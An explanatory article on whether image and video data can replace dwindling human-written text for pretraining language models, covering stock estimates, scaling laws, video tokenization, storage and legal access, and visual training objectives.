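# Can images and video replace scarce text as training data for AI?

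## Why would visual data be needed to keep language models improving?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, most of it from the public web. People write new text far more slowly than developers have enlarged their training sets, so researchers have tried to work out when the supply will run short and what could replace it. Images and video are an obvious candidate because cameras produce them in enormous quantities and they record much about the world that nobody has written down. It is less clear whether they can replace text, and the answer depends partly on what text is expected to contribute to training.

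### How a model learns from text

Models process data as tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) count about 0.8 English words per token in *Will we run out of data?*, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens. For images and video, the equivalent is a patch or feature of an image or video frame, which researchers call a visual token.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model most of its knowledge.

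Developers track a language model's progress by its loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss for a text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is more intuitive. In this example it is 4, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Loss matters mainly because models with a lower loss also tend to be better at answering questions, writing code and other useful tasks.

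A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla. In the form that Villalobos and colleagues use in their full paper, it reads:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the reducible loss (the part that better training can remove; the rest remains because some of language is unpredictable for any model), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Enlarging the model shrinks only the first term, so a developer who keeps doing this on a fixed body of text will push that term towards zero but be left with the second, which only more data can shrink. A shortage of text would therefore limit how far the loss could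 fall.

Both quantities also cost computation. Training takes about 6 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per parameter per token, which gives the rule

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 16 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10¹¹ by 1.6 × 10¹³ gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists 3.8 × 10²⁵ in its database of AI models.

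Each compute budget has a best split between model size and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at around 20 tokens per parameter. Under the rule above, the ideal amount of data then grows with the square root of compute, so a budget 100 times larger calls for ten times as many tokens.

### How much text there is

Most later discussion relies on Epoch AI's estimate from the same 2024 study. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

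Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text the indexed web holds, starting from the size of Google's index. They took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and calculated that the index contains about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Together, these figures give about 440 trillion tokens. The group's simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each figure, has a median of 510 trillion.

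Much of that text is of little use. Because heavy filtering improved models in experiments, the group judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. It then multiplied the remainder by up to five, because a model still learns something from a second or third pass over the same material. Ten to forty per cent of 510 trillion is between 51 trillion and 204 trillion, so the headline figure of 300 trillion counts a smaller body of distinct text more than once.

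The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, and describes current training sets as approaching that limit. This is hard to reconcile with what developers have disclosed. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The comparison is not exact, because training sets can include code, repeats and AI-generated text, but 10 trillion looks too low unless "high-quality" means something much stricter than "good enough to train on".

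### When developers would use it all

To estimate when training sets would match this stock in size, Villalobos and colleagues projected their growth, which had averaged about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. They averaged two projections, one that extends the historical trend and another that derives the need for data from forecasts of available compute. Their median estimate is that a single training run would use as much text as the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run of that size would use around 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

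The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the hundredfold increase needed to reach the compute figure above would take a little under three years, which again gives a date of roughly 2028.

But developers often have good reason not to train compute-optimally. Training happens once, whereas a deployed model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter on every token it processes. A smaller model is therefore cheaper to run, and a developer can make up for much of its smaller size by training it on more text. Researchers call this overtraining. Meta, for example, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens. That is 214 tokens per parameter, about eleven times the optimal ratio. By the formulas above, the same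 compute could have trained a model of some 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, less than a third of the text Meta used.

Overtraining by a factor of k raises the need for data by the square root of k if compute stays the same. Fivefold overtraining takes 2.2 times the text, which is about one year's growth in training sets, so Villalobos and colleagues find that it brings the date when text runs out forward to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times the text and moves the date to 2025, but this is an extreme scenario for the largest models. Llama 3 8B came close to hundredfold overtraining, but it is a small model, and overtraining a larger one takes more compute.

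Because demand for training text grows exponentially, a larger stock would not delay the shortage by much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social networks might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay it by only about a year and a half. They doubt that anyone could use this text, since doing so would violate users' privacy and the data is split among rival companies. Even a stock ten times larger would add only about two and a half years if demand kept growing at its historical rate. The same arithmetic will apply to any supply of images and video.

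### The forecast that failed, and the later ones

An earlier Epoch AI forecast was wrong. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

Two findings from 2023 overturned the prediction. The 2022 analysis had assumed that good text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers, totaling about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text alone can produce better models than curated collections. Since there is far more web text, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that a model can train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.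 These increases came mostly from a change in researchers' view of which text is usable. That view could well change again, and the next revision might lower the estimate.

The estimate of the stock has not changed since. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, still gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, though its wording on timing is a little more urgent, stating that public text "plausibly could be exhausted before 2027". In April 2026, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026*, repeated the projected exhaustion dates of 2026 to 2032. It also reported that some leading researchers believe the good text has already run out, which they call "peak data". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that by November 2026 the expert panel behind Stanford's AI100 study, which reviews the field every five years, had concluded that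 scaling was running short of new, high-quality data.

By a rough calculation, training sets growing from the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3 in April 2025 would reach the limit of 300 trillion around the end of 2026 if sizes grow 3.7-fold a year, the rate given on one of Epoch AI's pages, or in mid-2027 at the 2.7-fold rate in *AI in 2030*. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the size of the training sets behind several of their most resource-intensive models, so outsiders cannot tell whether one of them has already reached the limit. The web is also not replenishing the supply of human-written text as it used to. Stanford HAI cites a count by the firm Graphite in which AI systems wrote more than half of newly published online content from January 2025 onwards.

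After reaching the limit, developers could keep enlarging their models while training them on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would sustain improvement at a slowing rate for three to six years, until the data term in the scaling law dominates and the gains level off. They name AI-generated text, more efficient use of data and learning from other kinds of data as the most likely ways past that point, and expect such efforts to succeed. The AI100 panel instead points to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. Visual data is therefore one of several possible remedies, and the case for it depends on whether it does something the others do not, or does the same job more cheaply.

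### What "substitute" can mean

People who propose replacing text with images and video may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most ambitious claim is that visual data improves a model's performance on text. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same trillion tokens of text and gives one of them a large amount of video as well. If the claim is right, the model trained with video will predict text better or do better on written questions. In the scaling law, the video adds to D, as extra text would. The amount it adds per visual token is its text-equivalent value, which could be large, negligible or negative. Visual tokens also use compute, so on a fixed budget they leave less for other uses. One reason for doubt, given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that a single video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph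 of text, so developers would need new techniques to extract a useful training signal from video.

A more modest claim is that visual data adds other abilities, such as reading a chart, finding a fault in a photograph of a circuit board or judging whether a stack of boxes will fall over. A model can gain all of these while its text loss stays the same. These abilities may be reason enough for a company with a product to sell to train on video, and they would keep AI systems improving in a broad sense, but they would not relieve the shortage of text. Epoch AI argues that training data as a whole will last until 2030, partly because of multimodal data (images, video and audio). This argument depends on such data bringing "commensurate improvements in valuable AI capabilities", which need not be language capabilities.

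Finally, visual data may contain text. Software can transcribe scanned pages and recorded lectures, and developers can then train a model on the transcripts, so the model never has to learn from the images themselves. This yields real text tokens, although their quality may vary, and the supply is limited by the number of words people have printed or spoken on camera. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, so an hour of continuous talk yields between 7,500 and 12,000 tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assume in their estimates that a second of video holds as much information as 30 text tokens, which would put the same hour at 108,000, but they concede that the great majority of the useful information may be in the speech.

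## How much image and video data exists, and how much of it can be used?

The figure of 300 trillion tokens of usable text comes from a 2024 study by Villalobos and colleagues. They also estimated that the world's images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, compared with 510 trillion for the unfiltered text of the indexed web. That would mean a little over three times as much visual data as text. The 510 trillion estimate has a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The image and video estimates have no intervals, and both could change substantially if a few round assumptions were changed.

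### What the estimates count

The two visual estimates are counted in text tokens, not visual tokens. To make the conversion, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text would hold as much information as one image. An earlier experiment suggested that an image holds at least as much information as about three text tokens. Visual encoders, the networks that turn an image into visual tokens, often produce hundreds of tokens per image, though many of these probably repeat the same information. The group took the geometric mean of 3 and 300 and counted each image as 30 text tokens. This figure is a guess about information content, not a measurement of how much text images replaced when a model was trained on them.

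For images, the group assumed 30 tokens per photograph and a trillion photographs a year for ten years, which gives 300 trillion tokens. (The study's appendix gives "a couple trillion" photographs a year, which would double the total.) But this counts every photograph people take, including those that never leave a phone, and developers cannot get most of them. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new video dataset, reports that companies' proprietary collections have reached at least 100 billion images with accompanying text. That is about 1% of the ten trillion photographs in the estimate, or 3 trillion tokens at 30 tokens each.

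For video, Villalobos and colleagues started from YouTube's statement that users upload more than 500 hours of footage every minute, or about 0.946 trillion seconds a year. They assumed ten years of uploads at that rate and counted each second as one image. They then divided by 0.07, because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic and they wanted a figure for the whole internet. With the 30 tokens per second that they give, the calculation is:

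0.946 trillion seconds × 10 years × 30 tokens ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4,050 trillion tokens

This is three times the published figure of 1,350 trillion, which matches a rate of 10 tokens per second, so either the stated rate or the total is off by a factor of three. The discrepancy makes little difference to the group's conclusion that images and video would not change the outlook for data very much. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, adding the published visual stock to the raw text of the web would postpone the shortage by about a year and eight months. With the larger video figure, the delay would be a little over two and a half years.

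### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Later in 2024, Epoch AI returned to the question in a report on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030. It assumed there were about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, for a total of roughly 400 trillion tokens.

The figure of 22 is also a text equivalent, but Epoch AI derived it differently. One efficient encoder represents an image of 256 by 256 pixels with 32 visual tokens. Each visual token has 2¹¹ possible values and so carries at most 11 bits, while a typical text token has about 2¹⁶ possible values and carries at most about 16 bits. The image is therefore equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. Epoch AI calls the conversion "an extremely rough guess" and gives a range of 2 to 290 tokens. The low end comes from images of 32 by 32 pixels and from the rate at which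 people speak, and the high end comes from a less efficient encoder.

According to the report, data other than text could plausibly triple the supply of training data. Its central estimates are closer to a doubling, with 500 trillion tokens of text, about 440 trillion of images and video, and at most 100 trillion of audio. Even a tripling would cover only about 15 months of growth in training sets at the historical rate.

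Epoch AI's final estimate for 2030 is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of all kinds, with 80% confidence. (Another passage in the same report gives 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion.) The low end is below the central estimate for text alone because the interval also allows for a smaller web and heavy filtering. To illustrate the high end, Epoch AI starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion. It then assumes that this stock doubles by 2030, that developers discard 80% of it, and that they train on the remainder ten times, which gives 24 quadrillion. Most of the range comes from assumptions about conversion, filtering and repetition, and much less from uncertainty about how much image and video data exists.

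### How much video there is

The two studies differ most on the amount of video. The calculation by Villalobos and colleagues implies that the internet holds 135 trillion seconds, whereas Epoch AI uses 10 trillion. Both rely on YouTube's 7% share of traffic. Villalobos and colleagues scale up from that share, which assumes that other sites hold video in proportion to their traffic. This is hard to defend, because a good deal of the remaining traffic goes to search engines and other sites that host little video. Epoch AI considers 7% a large share for a single site and concludes that the total cannot be much greater than what YouTube holds. Its figure is probably too low, since TikTok, Instagram and Facebook also hold a lot of footage.

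The size of YouTube is better known, because Ryan McGrady and colleagues measured it by random sampling. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier in its web address. They generated identifiers at random, found what share led to a real video, and multiplied that share by the number of possible identifiers. Epoch AI cites an updated result of about 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds, which comes to 8.6 trillion seconds, or 2.4 billion hours. Ten years of uploads at 500 hours a minute would be 2.6 billion hours. The agreement is partly luck, because the upload rate has varied and people delete videos, but it suggests that the figure is about right.

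### How many tokens are in an hour of video

Hours are a more consistent unit than tokens, because the number of visual tokens in an hour of video depends on how often the developer samples a frame and how many tokens they use for each one. A common kind of encoder cuts each frame into square patches and produces one token per patch. With patches 14 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel frame gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, and a 336 by 336 pixel frame gives 24 × 24 = 576.

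The number of tokens in a video depends on how often a developer samples frames and how many tokens each frame gets. If one developer takes a frame every second and uses 256 tokens for each, an hour of video is 3,600 × 256 tokens, or about 920,000. If another takes a frame every five seconds and uses 576 tokens for each, the same hour is 720 × 576 tokens, or about 415,000. Both totals are correct, although they differ by a factor of 2.2.

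LAION-BVD, the largest open video dataset, contains 80 million videos. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2026 with the University of Tübingen and other partners. The current version of the paper puts the videos' total length at 13.5 million hours. An earlier version gave 10 million hours, and LAION's *Open Research Dataset* (2026), the project's web page, still cites the paper under its earlier title. Ten million hours would be 9.2 trillion tokens under the first set of choices and 4.1 trillion under the second. The table applies several conversion rates to the 13.5 million hours and to the 2.4 billion hours on YouTube.

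| Conversion | Tokens per hour | LAION-BVD | All of YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text equivalent, 22 per second (Epoch AI) | 79,000 | 1.1 trillion | 190 trillion |
| Text equivalent, 30 per second (Villalobos and colleagues) | 108,000 | 1.5 trillion | 260 trillion |
| Visual tokens, 576 every five seconds | 415,000 | 5.6 trillion | 990 trillion |
| Visual tokens, 256 every second | 920,000 | 12.4 trillion | 2,200 trillion |
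| Visual tokens, 1,024 every second | 3.7 million | 50 trillion | 8,800 trillion |

The last row uses the rate of Meta's Chameleon model, which represents an image of 512 by 512 pixels as 1,024 tokens. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI charged GPT-4o users for 255 tokens for an image of that size in June 2024. Token counts vary much less for text. Villalobos and colleagues found that common tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte, a difference of at most 2.5 times.

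A claim that a video collection holds more tokens than the whole web therefore means little by itself. YouTube has either two-fifths or seventeen times as many tokens as the indexed web has in text, depending on the row. Sampling frames five times as often would multiply the video count by five without adding any footage.

### Repeated frames and poor footage

Most frames in a video are nearly copies of their neighbors. In Latent Space's June 2026 podcast interview *Why Video Agent models are next*, Ethan He, who led work on video models at xAI and previously worked on Nvidia's Cosmos, explains that an encoder can therefore combine four time steps into one. A system that encodes each frame separately needs four times as many tokens for the same clip. File sizes also reflect this redundancy. Epoch AI notes that a typical high-resolution photograph takes up about 2 megabytes, while a second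 of ordinary high-definition video, with dozens of frames, takes up about 0.2 megabytes.

LAION-BVD gives a more direct measure. Hochlehnert and colleagues extracted still frames from the videos, removed black ones, and kept only those where the picture had changed noticeably. Nearly half of the videos yielded eight frames or fewer, and 13% yielded just one. The median video in the dataset lasts three and a half minutes, so one frame per second would have produced about 210.

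The team also split a sample of videos into scenes, which lasted 11 seconds on average, and estimated that the whole dataset would yield 1.8 billion scenes. At one frame per scene and 256 tokens per frame, LAION-BVD comes to about 0.46 trillion tokens, compared with 12.4 trillion at one frame per second. The lower figure better reflects how many different pictures the dataset contains, but it understates what a model could learn because it leaves out motion and speech, which developers can transcribe.

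Some footage is of little use at any sampling rate. The largest categories in LAION-BVD are "People & Blogs" at 22%, music at 13% and entertainment at 10%, and a music upload may show the same still picture throughout. To prepare clips for training, Hochlehnert and colleagues took 2.4 million videos at random, dropped those shorter than 10 seconds or longer than 30 minutes, and removed scenes in which nothing moved. This left 168,000 hours. If the sampled videos were of average length for the dataset, they totaled about 405,000 hours, so roughly 40% of the footage was kept. Some of the discarded footage might be valuable, since the 30-minute limit also excludes films, lectures and other long recordings.

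How strictly developers should filter video is still unclear. For text, researchers have compared many filtered and unfiltered sets by training models on them. Epoch AI had no similar evidence for video, and its worked example applied the same 80% discard rate to text and visual data, citing a text dataset as precedent. A result from LAION-BVD hints that light filtering may be enough for some purposes. Hochlehnert and colleagues trained ViCLIP, a model that learns to match clips to captions, once on 10 million LAION-BVD clips and once on 10 million heavily filtered clips from InternVid, an older dataset. The model trained on LAION-BVD scored an average of 2.1 percentage points higher on tests of recognizing actions and retrieving videos. However, different models captioned the two sets, so the difference may not come from the footage.

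The same experiments suggest that extra footage may add little. When the team increased the number of distinct clips from 10 million to 50 million and kept the amount of training the same, the average score rose from 60.9 to 61.5. The team repeated each run five times, so the gain is statistically clear, but it is small for five times as much data. However, ViCLIP is a small model with a narrow task, and a larger model might benefit more from the variety.

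People could easily record more video. Villalobos and colleagues point out that manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, over a thousand times the group's estimate of what is online. Text can't be increased this way, because people can't write a thousand times faster. But nearly all of the extra video would show scenes where nothing happens, such as a room, a street or the inside of a pocket.

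Many training methods also need text that describes what the footage shows, and the internet rarely supplies it. A picture of a mountain landscape, for example, might be titled "I'm so happy today". Developers therefore use another model to write captions. Hochlehnert and colleagues used 12,200 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s to caption 300 million frames, over five times as much as they used to train image models with the captions. At the same rate, captioning one frame per second of the full dataset would take about 2 million chip-hours. Of 134 of the team's video captions, 106 were accurate, 25 had a small mistake and three badly misdescribed the clip.

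Video can give developers more than copies of the pictures they already have, because frames from LAION-BVD are statistically quite different from the images on web pages. The team compared 100,000 frames with 100,000 images from a large web collection, using a measure that is close to zero when two samples come from the same source. Two samples of web images scored 0.16, whereas frames and web images scored 33.92.

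### Who can get at the video

Most of the footage a developer might want is on a few commercial platforms, and 97.1% of the videos in LAION-BVD come from YouTube. YouTube's terms of service prohibit downloading videos or collecting them with automated tools without permission. Platforms can also use technical measures to obstruct bulk downloading.

To build LAION-BVD, Hochlehnert and colleagues searched Common Crawl for links to videos and found 1.3 billion on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of these, using 2,000 virtual servers and a residential proxy network, which routes requests through home internet connections. About 60% of the attempts succeeded. Dead links must explain some of the failures, though the team does not say how many.

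If the remaining links worked equally often and led to videos of the same average length, the full list would give about 130 million hours. That is about 5% of the video on YouTube, or between 54 trillion and 120 trillion visual tokens under the two sets of choices above. The rest of YouTube is public too, but developers other than Google, which owns YouTube, would have to find the addresses some other way.

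This concentration gives video platforms more control over scraping than any single company has over the text of the web. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI argued that copyright was unlikely to shrink the supply of text by much, because individual writers would struggle to prove that a company had used their work and could rarely afford to sue, while large publishers could sell licenses. Both points also apply to people who make videos, but a platform that hosts billions of videos can slow down or block a scraper without going to court.

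The open dataset, LAION-BVD, doesn't solve the problem for companies either, because LAION released it for research only and prohibits commercial use. LAION also asks users to respect creators' copyright and the platforms' terms.

German courts have so far accepted LAION's own work as lawful, though only in a case about images. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over LAION-5B, a dataset of images from the web, and the appeal court found that LAION had not infringed copyright by creating it, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary of the ruling of 10 December 2025, explains that German law, following an EU directive, has an exception for text and data mining in scientific research, and that LAION qualifies as a non-commercial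 research association. The summary lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

A company that trains a product cannot rely on the same exception. EU law has a second exception that covers commercial data mining, but rightholders can opt out. The United States has no comparable exception for research, so developers there depend on the general doctrine of fair use. YouTube creators began suing AI companies over the use of their videos in 2024.

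### Storage, transfer and computing

Hochlehnert and colleagues think the main obstacle to large video datasets is the computing, storage and engineering work needed to download and process public video, rather than a lack of it. In the Latent Space interview, He estimated that a billion videos of 5 megabytes each would take up 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) as raw files, and that the encoded versions a developer keeps for training would take up about as much again.

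One of the hosts looked up Amazon's prices during the recording. Storing 5 petabytes costs around $100,000 a month, and moving it out of Amazon's cloud once costs around $230,000. He estimated the total at a few million dollars a month, excluding AI chips. At those prices, a team would have to store 10 petabytes and move all of it about four times a month to spend $2 million a month. That is possible for a group that runs many experiments, but a company with its own storage would pay much less.

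The billion videos in He's calculation are also very short. High-definition video takes up about a gigabyte an hour, by Epoch AI's figures, so 5 megabytes holds less than 20 seconds. At that rate, the 13.5 million hours of LAION-BVD would fill 13.5 petabytes and cost about $270,000 a month to store at the same prices. All of YouTube would fill 2,400 petabytes and cost about $48 million a month. The text of the entire indexed web, at 4 bytes per token, would fit into 2 petabytes.

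The largest AI companies could afford to store a copy of YouTube, though a university could not. For these companies, the computing needed to train on it is a harder limit than storage. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B on all of YouTube once would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 256 tokens per second of video. That is around ten times the compute of the largest training run on public record, and it doesn't include any training on text.

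## How does a language model learn from images and video?

Text is convenient to train on because each token is the correct answer to a prediction from the tokens before it. With images and video, a developer has to choose what the model should predict, such as a caption, a code that stands for part of the picture, the picture itself, or a more abstract representation of it. That choice affects what the model learns and determines whether it can use footage that nobody has described.

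### From a video frame to a training signal

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). To turn text into vectors, the model looks up each token in a table that has one vector for every token in its vocabulary. A table can't cover every possible picture, so video frames have to be converted into vectors another way.

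Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, used a fairly typical method in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained models from scratch on text and visual data together, which researchers call native multimodal pretraining. They took one frame from each second of video and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the frame consists of 150,528 numbers, or 588 for each of its 256 patches.

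A visual encoder then turns each patch into a feature, a vector that describes what the patch shows. The team's default encoder is SigLIP 2, which Google trained to match images with their captions. It processes all the patches of a frame together, so the feature for a patch of brown fur can also indicate that the fur belongs to a dog. The encoder is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the language model trains. Finally, the system multiplies each feature by a matrix of learned numbers to give it the length the transformer expects. The frame is now 256 visual tokens, with a marker at each end.

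The transformer processes visual and text tokens in a single sequence. When it predicts a text token, it can use only the tokens before it, since otherwise it could copy the answer. Patches have no natural order, so each one can use its whole frame, along with earlier frames and text. Training lowers the loss as it does for text, so a model learns from a picture only what improves the predictions the loss measures.

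### Predicting text with the image as context

The simplest option is to keep the ordinary text loss and use the image only as context. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, give a formula for this that amounts to:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the text positions only

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are all the tokens in the sequence, including the image tokens, and n is the number of text tokens to predict. The image tokens come first and influence every probability, but the sum has no terms for them, so the model never has to predict them.

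Suppose a photograph has the caption "a brown dog on a beach". The loss falls if the model recognizes the dog, its color and the beach. Working out how the waves are breaking or where the dog will be a second later doesn't lower the loss unless the text mentions it. This is a good way to teach a model to answer questions about pictures. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* that current multimodal models also learn from video mainly in this way.

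The method cannot use raw video, which has no captions, labels or transcripts. The loss is a sum over text positions, so without text there is no loss to reduce. Machine-written captions would supply some text, but producing them for a large collection takes a lot of compute, and they omit whatever the captioning model failed to detect. Transcripts take less compute, but people on camera often talk about things that are not shown.

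### Predicting the next discrete visual token

A model can learn from the picture itself if the loss includes the visual tokens. Next-token prediction needs a fixed vocabulary, because the model has to assign a probability to every option. A discrete tokenizer provides one for images. As Li and colleagues describe it, an encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. The tokenizer then replaces each vector with the number of the closest entry in a codebook, a learned list of standard vectors. A decoder can turn these numbers back into an approximate copy of the image.

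Emu3, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a well-known example. The preprint *Emu3* (2024) describes the method, and *Nature* published a later paper on the work in 2026. The codebook has 32,768 entries, and an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 4,096 tokens. A clip of four frames also becomes 4,096 tokens, because the tokenizer compresses video over time as well. The rest of the model is a standard language model with 8 billion parameters and a larger vocabulary. Its loss is:

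L = −Σ wᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over text and visual tokens

The weight wᵢ is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for visual tokens. Without the lower weight, the thousands of tokens in each image could outweigh the much shorter text.

To reduce this loss, the model has to predict how a picture continues, for instance where an edge leads, what the hidden half of an object looks like or where a moving car will be in the next frames. None of this requires captions. Emu3's training images and clips were still given captions so that the model could also generate pictures from descriptions. In part of the data, the caption comes after the visual tokens, which trains the model to describe what it has just processed. *Emu3.5* (2025) reports that the next version was trained on over 10 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos.

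The codebook makes this approach simple but discards information. Choosing one of 32,768 entries takes 15 bits, so 4,096 tokens hold at most 7.7 kilobytes. The four frames they replace contain 3.1 megabytes of raw pixel values, about 400 times as much. Much of the pixel data is redundant, but the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) calls the tokenizer a bottleneck, because the transformer cannot recover any detail that the tokenizer has dropped. Keeping more detail would take more tokens, and the sequences are already long. Emu3 can process 131,072 tokens at once, enough for 128 frames at this resolution, or a little over four seconds of video at 30 frames per second.

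Visual tokens are also much harder to predict than text. Li and colleagues trained language models with 0.6 billion parameters on several tokenizers with 16,384 codebook entries. The loss on image tokens, given a caption, ranged from 5.8 to 7.4, while the loss on text was about 2.9. These losses correspond to a perplexity of roughly 350 to 1,700 for image tokens and less than 20 for text tokens, which means the models were as uncertain as if they were choosing among that many equally likely options. Some of this gap probably comes from fine texture, which is hard to predict from a caption and the preceding patches.

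### Recovering an image from noise

A codebook is unnecessary if the model predicts continuous values. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, kept next-token prediction for text and combined it with diffusion, the method behind many image generators. In diffusion training, the developer adds random noise to an image and the model learns to estimate that noise, so that it can later remove it. The total loss is:

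L = L_text + λ · L_image

where λ sets how much the image loss counts. Tong and colleagues use the same approach with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that has a simpler formula. Let z₀ be the features of a clean frame, ε a set of random numbers of the same size, and t a random number between 0 and 1. The model receives a mixture of the two:

z_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · z₀

It then has to predict the difference between the clean features and the noise:

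L_image = average of ‖v(z_t, t, context) − (z₀ − ε)‖²

v is the model's prediction, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors. At t = 0.25, the input is three parts noise to one part image. The team sets λ to 3. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and takes 25 steps in the predicted direction.

What the model learns depends on the amount of noise. With a little noise, most of the frame is still visible and the model only has to restore fine detail. When the noise is heavy enough to hide most of the frame, the model has to infer the contents from the caption or from earlier frames. Tong and colleagues favor high noise levels in training. Earlier frames can serve as context without a caption, so the method also works on raw video, and the team included footage without any text in their training data.

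One drawback is that when text follows an image, the model must predict that text during training from the noisy version of the image, so it may have to caption a picture that is barely recognizable.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with Meta's Chameleon, which uses discrete image tokens. The autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then rebuild it) differed only in whether they had a codebook. Their model described images as well as Chameleon with 22% of the training compute and matched its text perplexity with 50% to 60%. The text result suggests that discrete image tokens can interfere with learning text. However, the Chameleon models also had a slightly different transformer design and a lower learning rate to keep training stable, so the codebook may not explain the whole difference.

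### Repeated frames and useless detail

Any method that predicts visual content faces the problem that much of a video is either too easy to predict or not worth predicting.

Much of a video frame is easy to predict from neighboring frames, because backgrounds rarely change and most objects move smoothly. Video compression relies on this. As *Codec-guided Selection Cheaply Removes Redundant Frames for Video LMMs* (2026) explains, standards such as H.264 store a complete frame only occasionally. For each block of pixels in most other frames, the software looks for a similar block in a frame it has already processed, then stores how far the block has moved and how its pixels differ.

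The repetition remains after a visual encoder has processed the frames. *Quant VideoGen* (2026) reports that tokens at the same position in neighboring frames are often very similar. The encoder in *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) therefore uses the motion information in compressed files to select patches, and keeps 3.1% to 25% of them in densely sampled video. According to *CoPE-VideoLM* (2026), most video language models ignore this information and encode every sampled frame in full.

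If a wall looks the same in two frames, a model can predict the second by copying the first. The loss will be low, but the model will have learned almost nothing about walls. Sampling fewer frames makes copying less effective because people have more time to move, or the scene to change, between frames. Tong and colleagues use one frame per second, and Hwang and colleagues use one every five seconds. But sampling fewer frames also misses fast events, such as a glass falling off a table and breaking between two frames.

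Detail that is not worth predicting is a problem mainly for models that predict pixels. In a video of a child running past a tree on a windy day, a squared error over pixels counts a leaf as much as an equally large part of the child, and there may be far more leaves. The leaves' exact positions are close to random, so the model could use many of its parameters to predict them and reduce its loss only slightly. Most questions about the scene would require knowing only that the tree is moving in the wind.

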